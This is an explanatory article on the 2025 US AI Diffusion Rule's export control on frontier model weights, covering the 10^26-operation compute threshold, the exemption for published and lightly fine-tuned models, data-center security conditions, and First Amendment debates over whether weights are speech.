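# US export controls on AI model weights: the exemption for open models and the fine-tuning threshold

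## US export controls and the 2025 rule on AI model weights

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that put the model weights of the most heavily trained artificial intelligence (AI) models under export control. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download, as well as private models built from them with only a limited amount of further training. The department never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, and repealed it on November 19, 2026.

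The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export rules for civilian and dual-use goods, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has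 never been enforced." Any account of how the control would have worked therefore has to rest on the rule's text and BIS's explanation of it.

### Exports, licenses and the control list

The term "export" has a broader meaning in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) than in everyday speech. Sending an item out of the United States is an export whether it is sent physically or over a network, so uploading a file to a server in Frankfurt counts. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a "reexport," and a change of user or use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer." Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to that person's country. These distinctions were written with machinery and blueprints in mind, but they matter at least as much for a file that anyone with access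 can copy in minutes.

Most American goods are exported without a license. Those that may need one are on the Commerce Control List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes Commerce to maintain the list, require licenses for items on it and investigate violations, according to GAO. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as distinct from equipment (A) or software (D).

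A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. For many items, BIS also sets out in the regulations how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of approval", it normally grants the license unless it finds a problem, and under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. A "license exception" allows an exporter to go ahead without applying for a license if the transaction meets the listed conditions.

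### What weights are and why BIS wanted to control them

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its designers choose the operations and their arrangement, which together make up the model's architecture. The program produces nothing useful until the developer trains it on large quantities of data. During training, an optimization algorithm scores the program's outputs and adjusts numerical values, called weights, that determine how much the results of different operations count. The rule also used the word "parameters," which it defined as any value learned during training.

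A model's finished weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per parameter, the file for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the outputs. The rule defined a closed-weight model as any model whose weights had not been published, whoever made it. Under this definition, a hospital that downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records and keeps the result to itself has a closed-weight model.

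The weights control grew out of controls on chips. In October 2022 BIS began to restrict sales of advanced computing chips to China, because it had concluded that military and intelligence services there would use AI for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. It extended the restrictions to more countries in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for such chips worldwide, with exceptions and quotas. But a government that cannot buy the chips to train an advanced model could still obtain a model that someone else has trained. BIS argued that the controls on chips and weights supported each other. An adversary might copy or reverse-engineer a model's architecture, since much of that knowledge is public, but it could not use the architecture without weights, and it would need thousands of advanced chips to produce its own.

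BIS had further reasons for singling out weights. Developers usually build in safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon, and someone who holds the weights can remove these more easily than someone who only has access to the chatbot. BIS also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and argued that diversion was a greater danger for weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Theft of weights is also harder to undo than theft of chips, since a stolen shipment contains only a limited number of chips. A terrorist organization that obtained the weights of an advanced model could have the model's full abilities permanently.

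BIS still saw reasons to let weights leave the United States. It expected American developers to need storage abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it thought foreign firms would find uses for advanced models that American firms would miss. Its stated aim was to allow the weights of the most advanced US models to be stored outside the country only under strict security. BIS therefore needed a way to identify the most advanced models.

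### How to count training compute

BIS chose to go by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Nobody tallies these one at a time. For the language models in common use, the usual estimate needs only two quantities, the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) in the training data. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The estimate is

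C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model reads the text and predicts what comes next. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations per parameter per token. In the backward pass the training program works out how to change the parameters to make the prediction better. For each layer of the model it has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4 more operations.

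Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20, operations. The rule's threshold was 10^26 operations, about 238,000 times as many. To reach it, a model of this size would have to train on roughly 238 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number used per token, not the total. These two points don't matter much for a model far from the threshold, but they could for one close to it.

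Performing 10^26 operations would take 20,000 chips about 145 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible figure for a modern AI chip in a large training run. This fits BIS's description of the models it had in mind, which require thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

### Why compute, and why 10^26

BIS was concerned with what a model can do, and it used compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited published research finding that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the compute. Researchers disagree over whether it is better to add parameters or data, but according to BIS they broadly agree that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. BIS added that developers of advanced models set a compute budget before they start.

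This last point seems to me-too obvious to need stating, but it may be the best argument for the measure.

Developers know how much compute they plan to use, so they can tell before training starts whether the finished model will need a license, which no capability test would let them do.

The qualification about a fixed architecture matters, though, because training methods improve, and a better method gets more ability out of the same number of operations. BIS acknowledged this elsewhere in the document when it attributed the lead of closed models partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances." Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore differ considerably in ability, and a threshold that marks the frontier in one year will be behind it a few years later. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

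BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. It said that controlling models below the threshold would be pointless, even though they had shown "concerning capabilities," because developers already stored such models around the world and foreign suppliers offered comparable ones. It also said that technical experts across the US government agreed that the next generation of models, trained above the threshold, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

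The first argument is a checkable claim about the market at the time. The second is a forecast, and BIS published no measurements to support it. Its explanation does not show that dangerous abilities appear at 10^26 rather than at half or three times that figure. The threshold is perhaps better understood as a practical choice, since it spared nearly every model then in circulation but would catch the ones that the leading developers were about to build.

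### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry controlled the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included both initial training and later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the data. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train its own private model and another 10^25 to fine-tune it would reach the threshold.

The entry did not cover three groups of models, even if their training used more than 10^26 operations: published models, closed models made from published ones with limited further training, and closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. BIS expected the control not to affect the vast majority of AI technology.

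Exporters needed a license to export the remaining model weights to any destination. BIS gave "regional stability" as the main reason for control and added anti-terrorism controls for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

BIS would have treated applications differently depending on where the recipient had its headquarters. The rule listed the United States and eighteen partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS had picked places whose governments take measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose firms it expected to put advanced models to good use. It would have applied a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters anywhere else, which included India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and Switzerland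 as well as China and Russia.

The explanatory part of the document is inconsistent on this point. One passage sets out a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights, and a later one sets out a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. Section 742.6(b)(14) of the regulation, which would have bound BIS and exporters, applied the presumption of denial only to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations.

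The rule was less strict about deemed exports. It lifted the license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed destinations. Without this exemption, an American laboratory would have needed a license before letting an Indian or Chinese engineer on its staff work with the weights.

### License Exception AIA

Companies from the nineteen destinations would seldom have had to apply for a license. License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) allowed the export of controlled weights to any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in a listed destination. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the entity could be located anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China.

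The license requirement depended on a company's home country rather than the location of its data center. A French firm could have received controlled weights at its data center in Brazil without a license, but a Brazilian firm with a data center in France would have needed one, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS probably reasoned that a parent company has more control over what happens to the weights than the host country does, though it did not put it in those words.

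The exception set security conditions for the facility where the weights were stored, which are listed in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation. The facility had to meet a demanding federal standard for information security, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. It could have no windows in the core server areas, and it needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet staff, run a program against insider threats and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet these requirements.

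Some of the conditions applied specifically to weights. The operator had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organization used. It also had to review every interface through which someone might reach the weights, determine the data rate the interface needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap the flow at that rate. If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow and thoroughly reviewed API. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which could be extracted in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second. A busy commercial service sends out far more than this, so the stricter requirement would have applied to most high-traffic interfaces.

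### Weights trained abroad on controlled chips

If the rule had covered only exports from the United States, developers could have avoided it by training their models abroad. BIS prevented this with a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods because American technology was used to make them.

Most advanced AI chips are designed and made with American software and technology, wherever the factory is. An earlier foreign direct product rule already brought many of those chips under the EAR, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere in the world. The new provision, section 734.9(l), then treated a data center as a kind of plant and its chips and servers as "major components" of that plant. If those components were subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items, any weights above the threshold that the data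 center produced were also subject to the EAR.

Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates had trained a model in Abu Dhabi with 2 × 10^26 operations, on chips made in Taiwan with American design software. If the company kept the weights private and wanted to send them to a partner in Brazil, it would have needed a license from BIS, with a presumption of denial, even if no American had worked on the model. Doing the last part of the work on other hardware would not have removed this requirement, because a note to the provision specified that foreign-made weights remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to shrink the model).

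Foreign weights under US jurisdiction did not always require a license. BIS pointed out that weights trained abroad fell under the same license requirements and exceptions as American ones, so a German company moving its own model between two secure facilities in Europe could have relied on License Exception AIA. The provision covered foreign weights only because of the chips used to train them, so a developer that trained on hardware free of American technology would have been outside it. BIS maintained that nobody could train at this scale without advanced computing chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

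### Cloud providers and red flag 28

A foreign company could also get around the control by setting up an American subsidiary, which could rent computing power from an American cloud provider to train a model. When the provider handed over the finished weights, both parties were in the United States, so nothing had been exported. The subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent.

BIS responded with guidance instead of a new license requirement. The EAR list "red flags," warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which covered companies that provided computing services to help train a model under ECCN 4E091. It applied when the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the nineteen listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and,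 if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that one was required. A provider that went ahead regardless risked liability for aiding and abetting if the weights were later exported unlawfully.

The rule's chip controls also used ECCN 4E091. A company that received advanced chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not rent them to anyone based outside the listed destinations for training a 4E091 model. Data center operators with "validated end user" status, which let them import chips in bulk, had to accept limits on where and for whom they trained such models. The definition of a controlled model therefore determined both who could receive model weights and how large a training run much of the world could carry out on American technology without permission.

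### Access without the weights

The rule placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or an API. A software company in São Paulo could have kept sending requests to the most advanced American models, including models whose weights BIS would almost certainly not have let it hold. Under the guidelines for data center operators, there was also no new restriction on renting chips to run a model rather than train one, and this would change only if equivalent restrictions were introduced for computing resources inside the United States.

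BIS saw this as a way to spread the benefits of advanced models while keeping the weights in secure places. The approach fits the reasons BIS gave for controlling weights. A customer who uses a model through an API never holds the weights and so cannot copy them or pass them on, and the developer's safeguards stay in place. The developer can also cut off an account that misuses the service, but it cannot recall weights once someone else has a copy.

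## Why published model weights fell outside the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule let developers publish the weights of models of any size without a license. By BIS's own reasoning, a published model above the threshold should have been more worrying than a private one, because a developer that publishes weights gives up the control it would keep by offering the model through an API. BIS allowed publication for two reasons. First, the EAR generally do not apply to technology and software that are already public, a principle much older than the rule. Second, BIS judged that, in January 2025, open models were doing more good than harm.

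### The test in section 734.7

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and falls outside the EAR, once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

Five examples follow:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants one
- libraries and other public collections
- unlimited distribution at a conference or similar event that the interested public can attend
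- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website
- submission of manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and the like to reviewers, researchers or conference organizers, with the intention that they become public if accepted

Because "such as" introduces the list, other ways of making something public can also count. BIS adopted the current definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) and last amended the section in April 2024, about nine months before the AI Diffusion Rule.

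The first sentence of Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 applied this test to AI by excluding from control the parameters of any model that had been "published" as section 734.7(a) defines the word. BIS began the sentence with "In accordance with § 734.7," presenting the exemption as a consequence of existing law. A law firm's summary, National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), explained it the same way. Published weights would probably have been outside the control even if BIS had left the sentence out.

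The note's next sentence went beyond section 734.7 by exempting private models derived from published ones. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, section 734.7 does not cover the new weights because they are unpublished. They were exempt only because BIS chose to exempt them.

This reasoning assumes that weights are "technology" or "software," the only things section 734.7 covers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the EAR define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item, and it is debatable whether a file of numbers fits. But BIS had put weights in the technology group of the control list, so it could hardly have argued that they stopped being technology once they were published.

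### BIS's judgment "for now"

BIS based its policy argument on the state of open models in January 2025, when it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS and other agencies also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they did not share. The exemption therefore gave up very little control at the time, since no known published model exceeded the threshold.

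BIS then listed the benefits of published weights. Small research groups could use them to study whether models are safe and trustworthy, and to work on defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that require expertise the leading developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation, where small firms had used open-weight models to build many of the best applications. Governments and independent researchers could also examine published models for risks and develop ways to reduce them.

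BIS wrote that a closed model, unlike an open one, can be exploited only by its developer, those who negotiate with the developer or a deployer, and thieves. But elsewhere in the same document, BIS counted on apps and APIs to bring the benefits of closed models to users all over the world. The advantage of open weights is therefore narrower than BIS suggested. It is limited to what people can do only with the weights themselves, such as inspecting them, retraining them freely or running the model on their own machines.

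BIS concluded that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a license outweighed the risks. To support the exemption, it cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 30, 2024, report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA had advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them at that stage. BIS cited the report again when it promised that the government would keep watching for risks from open-weight models and consider what to do if those risks grew.

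BIS published no estimate of the risks and did not explain what evidence would change its conclusion. Later evidence has weakened its premise that open models lag behind. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) place several Chinese open-weight families at or near the frontier. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptics rated the open-weight Kimi K3 of July 2026 highly. If the rule had survived, BIS would have had good reason to repeat its assessment. But a different conclusion alone would not have brought published weights under control, because section 734.7 would have kept them outside the EAR until BIS amended that section too.

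### Hard cases

For a model above the threshold, the need for a license could depend on whether its weights counted as "published," and several common ways of releasing a model do not clearly fit that term.

Many developers require people to fill in a form before downloading the weights. Under Section 734.7, material can count as published if it is available by subscription "without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" it, so requiring registration or payment does not by itself disqualify the weights. A form that automatically approves everyone looks much like a subscription. If the company reviews the forms and rejects some applicants, the weights are no longer available to any individual who wants them.

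Institutions that apply the test paraphrase it differently. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* refers to websites with "no access controls," which might rule out even a login page, while under Berkeley Lab's *Publicly Available*, material qualifies if it is "generally accessible to the interested public." The regulation requires only that the site be available to the public, and it does not expressly address an access form that admits everyone except residents of certain countries. A cautious lawyer would probably treat weights behind such a form as unpublished.

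Licenses raise a more awkward problem, because the test depends on whether further dissemination is restricted, and many open-weight models come with such restrictions. Meta's license for its Llama models is the best-known example. It lets people download, modify and redistribute the weights, but anyone who redistributes them must include the license and display the words "Built with Llama." Users must follow an acceptable use policy. A company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission.

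On a strict reading, the duty to attach a license is itself a restriction on dissemination. A Llama model trained with 10^26 operations would then have been closed-weight under the rule, even with millions of copies in circulation. The examples in section 734.7 count against this reading. Library books and journals qualify as published, although copyright normally forbids readers to copy and distribute them, and Llama's terms are more generous. The comparison is imperfect because readers can a restate a book's contents in their own words, while a model can be passed on only by copying its weights, but Meta's license allows that copying. The license's limits on use matter less, because the test concerns dissemination.

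A license that prohibited all redistribution would be much harder to judge, and one that required recipients to keep the weights confidential would clearly fail the test. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, so some of these terms might have little legal force.

BIS very probably meant to exempt models like Llama. It treated "open-weight" as a synonym for "published" and left no category between open and closed. But it did not mention license terms, although the EAR once did so for encryption. An older version of the encryption provisions, reproduced in the legal database Casemine, covered publicly available source code even if users had agreed to pay a royalty on products developed from it. Section 734.7 has no equivalent sentence.

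Giving weights only to selected researchers is not publication in the ordinary sense. However, the last example in section 734.7 lets people send material intended for publication to "researchers conducting fundamental research," as well as to co-authors, editors and reviewers. A laboratory that sent its weights to university groups abroad for testing before an open release could perhaps rely on this. But the wording suits a journal article better, because no editor accepts or rejects a set of weights. The list of materials also includes datasets and algorithms but not parameters, which would have to count as "some other representation of knowledge." A permanent program that gave weights only to vetted researchers would not qualify, because the developer would not intend to make the weights public.

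Weights released only to a restricted group can also leak. Meta offered the first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Section 734.7 requires that the material be available to the public, but it doesn't address who made it available or whether they had the right to. Taken literally, it treats stolen weights as published as soon as a thief posts them on an open website. After that, nobody would need a license to export them, including the company they were stolen from. A court might be unwilling to let a thief remove an item from export control, but it would have to add a condition that the section doesn't contain.

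BIS did not directly address whether leaked weights count as published, but it listed "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among the people who can use a closed model. This implies that theft alone does not make a model published, but it leaves open whether the model becomes published once the thief posts the weights. Either way, anyone who sent controlled weights abroad without authorization before they became public would have violated the rule. If leaked weights did count as published, a leak could also have loosened the control for other developers, because the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one.

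A model offered only through an API is an easier case, because the public receives its answers and never its parameters. The weights remain unpublished however many people use the service. Harvard Law Review's June 2026 essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* blurs the distinction between access to a model and publication of its weights. That month Commerce had ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. The essay suggests that section 734.7 offered the company "a plausible out" because it exempts widely disseminated software. But Anthropic had made only access to the models widely available, and the essay itself notes that users never see the weights, architecture or source code.

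The stronger objection to the order was that using a model remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026).

### How encryption lost the exemption

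Since section 734.7 is a regulation, BIS could amend it to keep weights under the EAR even after publication. The statute does not obviously prevent this. Harvard Law Review notes that Congress has barred the government from using its emergency sanctions powers to control "informational materials," but that the EAR have no such limit.

BIS has already made two exceptions to the publication rule. One, added in January 2020, covers files for making firearms with a 3D printer or other computer-controlled machine. If such a file is ready to go into the machine, it stays subject to the EAR even when posted online. The other concerns encryption and is much older.

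Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition. An executive order in November 1996 transferred most of it to the Commerce Control List. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) contains questions and answers on when publishing technology removes it from control, with a warning that they do not apply to the transferred encryption software or its source code. In a control list note that it reprinted in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained that it controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value."

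BIS could have written the same sentence about model weights, and with more justification, since hardly anyone downloads weights in order to read them.

The encryption controls became milder over time. The older provisions on Casemine let people export publicly available encryption source code after notifying the government, without waiting for a license. Under the current section 734.7, published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code (the machine-readable form of a program) and the matching source code meets conditions set out elsewhere in the regulations. A similar approach to weights could fall between requiring a license and leaving publication unrestricted, for example by requiring developers to notify BIS before publishing a model above the threshold. Notice would give officials time to examine the model but not the power to stop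 its release.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once weights are public and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A rule controlling published weights would achieve little if it regulated only the people who downloaded them later. In practice, the government would have to require permission before publication, which raises a constitutional problem.

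### What the courts decided about code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints," rules that require official approval before people can speak. The encryption controls worked this way, and two cases from the 1990s tested them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts both cases and concludes that they established less than their reputation suggests.

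Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued and won. The district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and suggested that even object code was protected.

On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him but limited its ruling to source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do. The panel held that the code was still protected, because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run. It also objected to the licensing system, under which officials could delay publication indefinitely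 without clear criteria.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. By Rozenshtein's account, the government settled before the larger group could rule. The opinion therefore binds no court, although other judges have often cited it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange "information and ideas about computer programming." Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export controls, and said that what the code could do was relevant to the government's interest in regulating it. The decision is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

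*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore exaggerates when it claims that courts have consistently protected computer code and that any prior restraint on publishing it must pass "strict scrutiny." That test requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, which it rarely manages. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to the source code of a program for unlocking DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the code. It treated the order as a restriction on what the program did, with only an incidental effect on speech.

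### Whether weights are speech

None of these cases involved model weights. Rozenshtein argues that weights are unprotected because they serve mainly to instruct a machine. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean by looking at them. On this view, weights resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel expressly declined to rule on.

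One reply is that researchers do learn from weights by analyzing them with software to find out how a model works, and that a paper about the model is a poor substitute. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If an object became speech merely because people can learn about it by examining it, everything would be speech.

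He also considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like a seismograph's output, which is just as hard to read and may still be protected. He replies that people mostly use weights to run a model and seldom as a description of anything. That seems right for most downloads, but less so when a research group publishes a model so that others can check its results.

Weights also differ from encryption software in a way that helps the government. Someone who had Bernstein's source code could compile it into a working program almost at once, so the government could not suppress the program without suppressing the text. A paper and source code describing a large AI model give the reader the ideas but not the trained model, which would take thousands of chips to reproduce. A license requirement for weights could therefore leave scientists free to discuss nearly everything about how the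 model works.

An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech," protected by strict scrutiny, because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes that this is contestable. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), which the policy group submitted to NTIA for its report, also holds that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models.

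Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes that a model's output is someone's speech. ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle, but the user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. But the article does not claim that the First Amendment is irrelevant to weights.

Rozenshtein too leaves room for exceptions. The government cannot ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and a ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He doubts this matters much as long as most users can reach models through the cloud. His argument is weaker for those who cannot, such as people working with confidential records that must not leave the building. A developer might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. That would be expression, but he thinks the government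 could still prevail if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more expression than necessary.

Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument about weights as such, but no court has had to decide the question, and the Supreme Court may not be receptive to the government. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still foresee legal trouble, classifying restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

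### Designing a license for an uncertain right

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Vagle (2026) argued that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that the government should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them regardless. That same month, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described an unpublished Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models.

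There is a practical case for Vagle's approach. If courts eventually decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a system without safeguards at the first challenge, perhaps after years of enforcement. Adding safeguards would take the government some time and paperwork, which would be unnecessary if courts decide that weights are not speech.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law, is the classic statement of such safeguards. A censor may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period before approving it or going to court, where the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The court must then decide quickly.

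The licensing system for ECCN 4E091 would not have met these conditions. It set a presumption of denial for most of the world, so applicants had to persuade BIS to grant a license. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which people ordinarily challenge federal agencies in court. BIS could run such a system for private transfers with relatively little constitutional risk, but applying it to publication would have invited the objections that the Ninth Circuit panel raised in Bernstein's case.

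## How the best open model set the threshold for closed ones

Open models could also exempt some closed models from the control. Under Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, a company needed no license for a closed model's weights if it had trained the model with less compute than it would take to match the best open model. BIS reasoned that once everyone can download the most powerful open model, people with harmful aims have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. It also wanted to reduce the economic impact on developers of closed models.

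This argument depends on which model is more powerful, but Note 2 compared models by training operations. The two measures diverge when open developers train more efficiently than closed ones, as some have since about the time BIS issued the rule.

### The threshold step by step

An exporter would start from the most advanced published model, as measured by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks," which are standard tests of what models can do. The exporter would then estimate how many operations were needed to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This number is referred to here as the reference compute, or R. If the exporter had trained its own closed model with fewer operations than R, that model was exempt.

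ECCN 4E091 did not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in the first place, so R mattered only if it was higher than that. A closed model trained with C operations came under the control if

C ≥ max(10^26, R)

which means that the working threshold was 10^26 or R, whichever was higher.

Suppose a laboratory had published a model so good that matching it would take 4 × 10^26 operations. A company with a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could then have sent the weights to a Brazilian firm without a license under this entry. The day before publication, its license application would have faced a presumption of denial. A company whose model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations or more would still have needed a license, because the note exempted only models trained with fewer operations than the threshold. The limit on further training for a private derivative of an open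 model would have risen to 10^26 operations, a quarter of the threshold.

A higher threshold would also have affected the rule's limits on renting out chips, which relied on the same definition of a controlled model. Section 734.7 does not distinguish between American and foreign publishers, so a Chinese company could have raised the US threshold by putting a model online.

### What went into R

In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff described the threshold as rising with published models. In explaining the limit on further training, it also equated R with the compute the developer of the best open model had actually used. R can differ greatly from that figure. If a developer spent 5 × 10^26 operations on an open model that others could match with 8 × 10^25, R would be 8 × 10^25 and the threshold would stay at 10^26.

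BIS did not explain why it chose a hypothetical figure over the actual one. One practical advantage is that the hypothetical figure does not depend on developers disclosing their actual compute, which they often keep secret. Using it also prevented a company from raising the threshold for its own closed models by publishing a strong model that it had trained inefficiently. R could exceed the actual figure if a developer published its weights but kept an unusually efficient training method secret.

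BIS included the benchmarks because compute alone cannot show which open model is best. But it did not say which ones to use or how to weight them, and the leading models are often too close to rank clearly. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 figures, two open models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, score 148 (margin of error 145 to 155) and 146 (143 to 152). Either could be the better model, and Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 38 percent more operations to train.

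As training methods improve, the compute needed to match any particular open model falls. To give exporters certainty, Note 2 specified that R "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements," so a developer planning a long training run could count on the threshold not falling. Without this provision, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations while R stood at 4 × 10^26, and a newly published method could then have halved R and brought the same weights back under control.

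It is less clear what would have happened if a new and better open model had taken less compute to match than the old one. On a narrow reading, the sentence protected only the old model's figure, and R would have fallen to the new model's figure. On a broader reading, R could never fall below its highest value. The broader reading fits the stated purpose better, since an exporter would have little certainty if the next release could undo the exemption.

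### Who could determine R

BIS gave exporters two ways to find out whether the exemption applied. They could classify a model themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Or they could send BIS a classification request, the usual way to ask which control-list entry covers an item. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested the request for exporters who found self-classification difficult.

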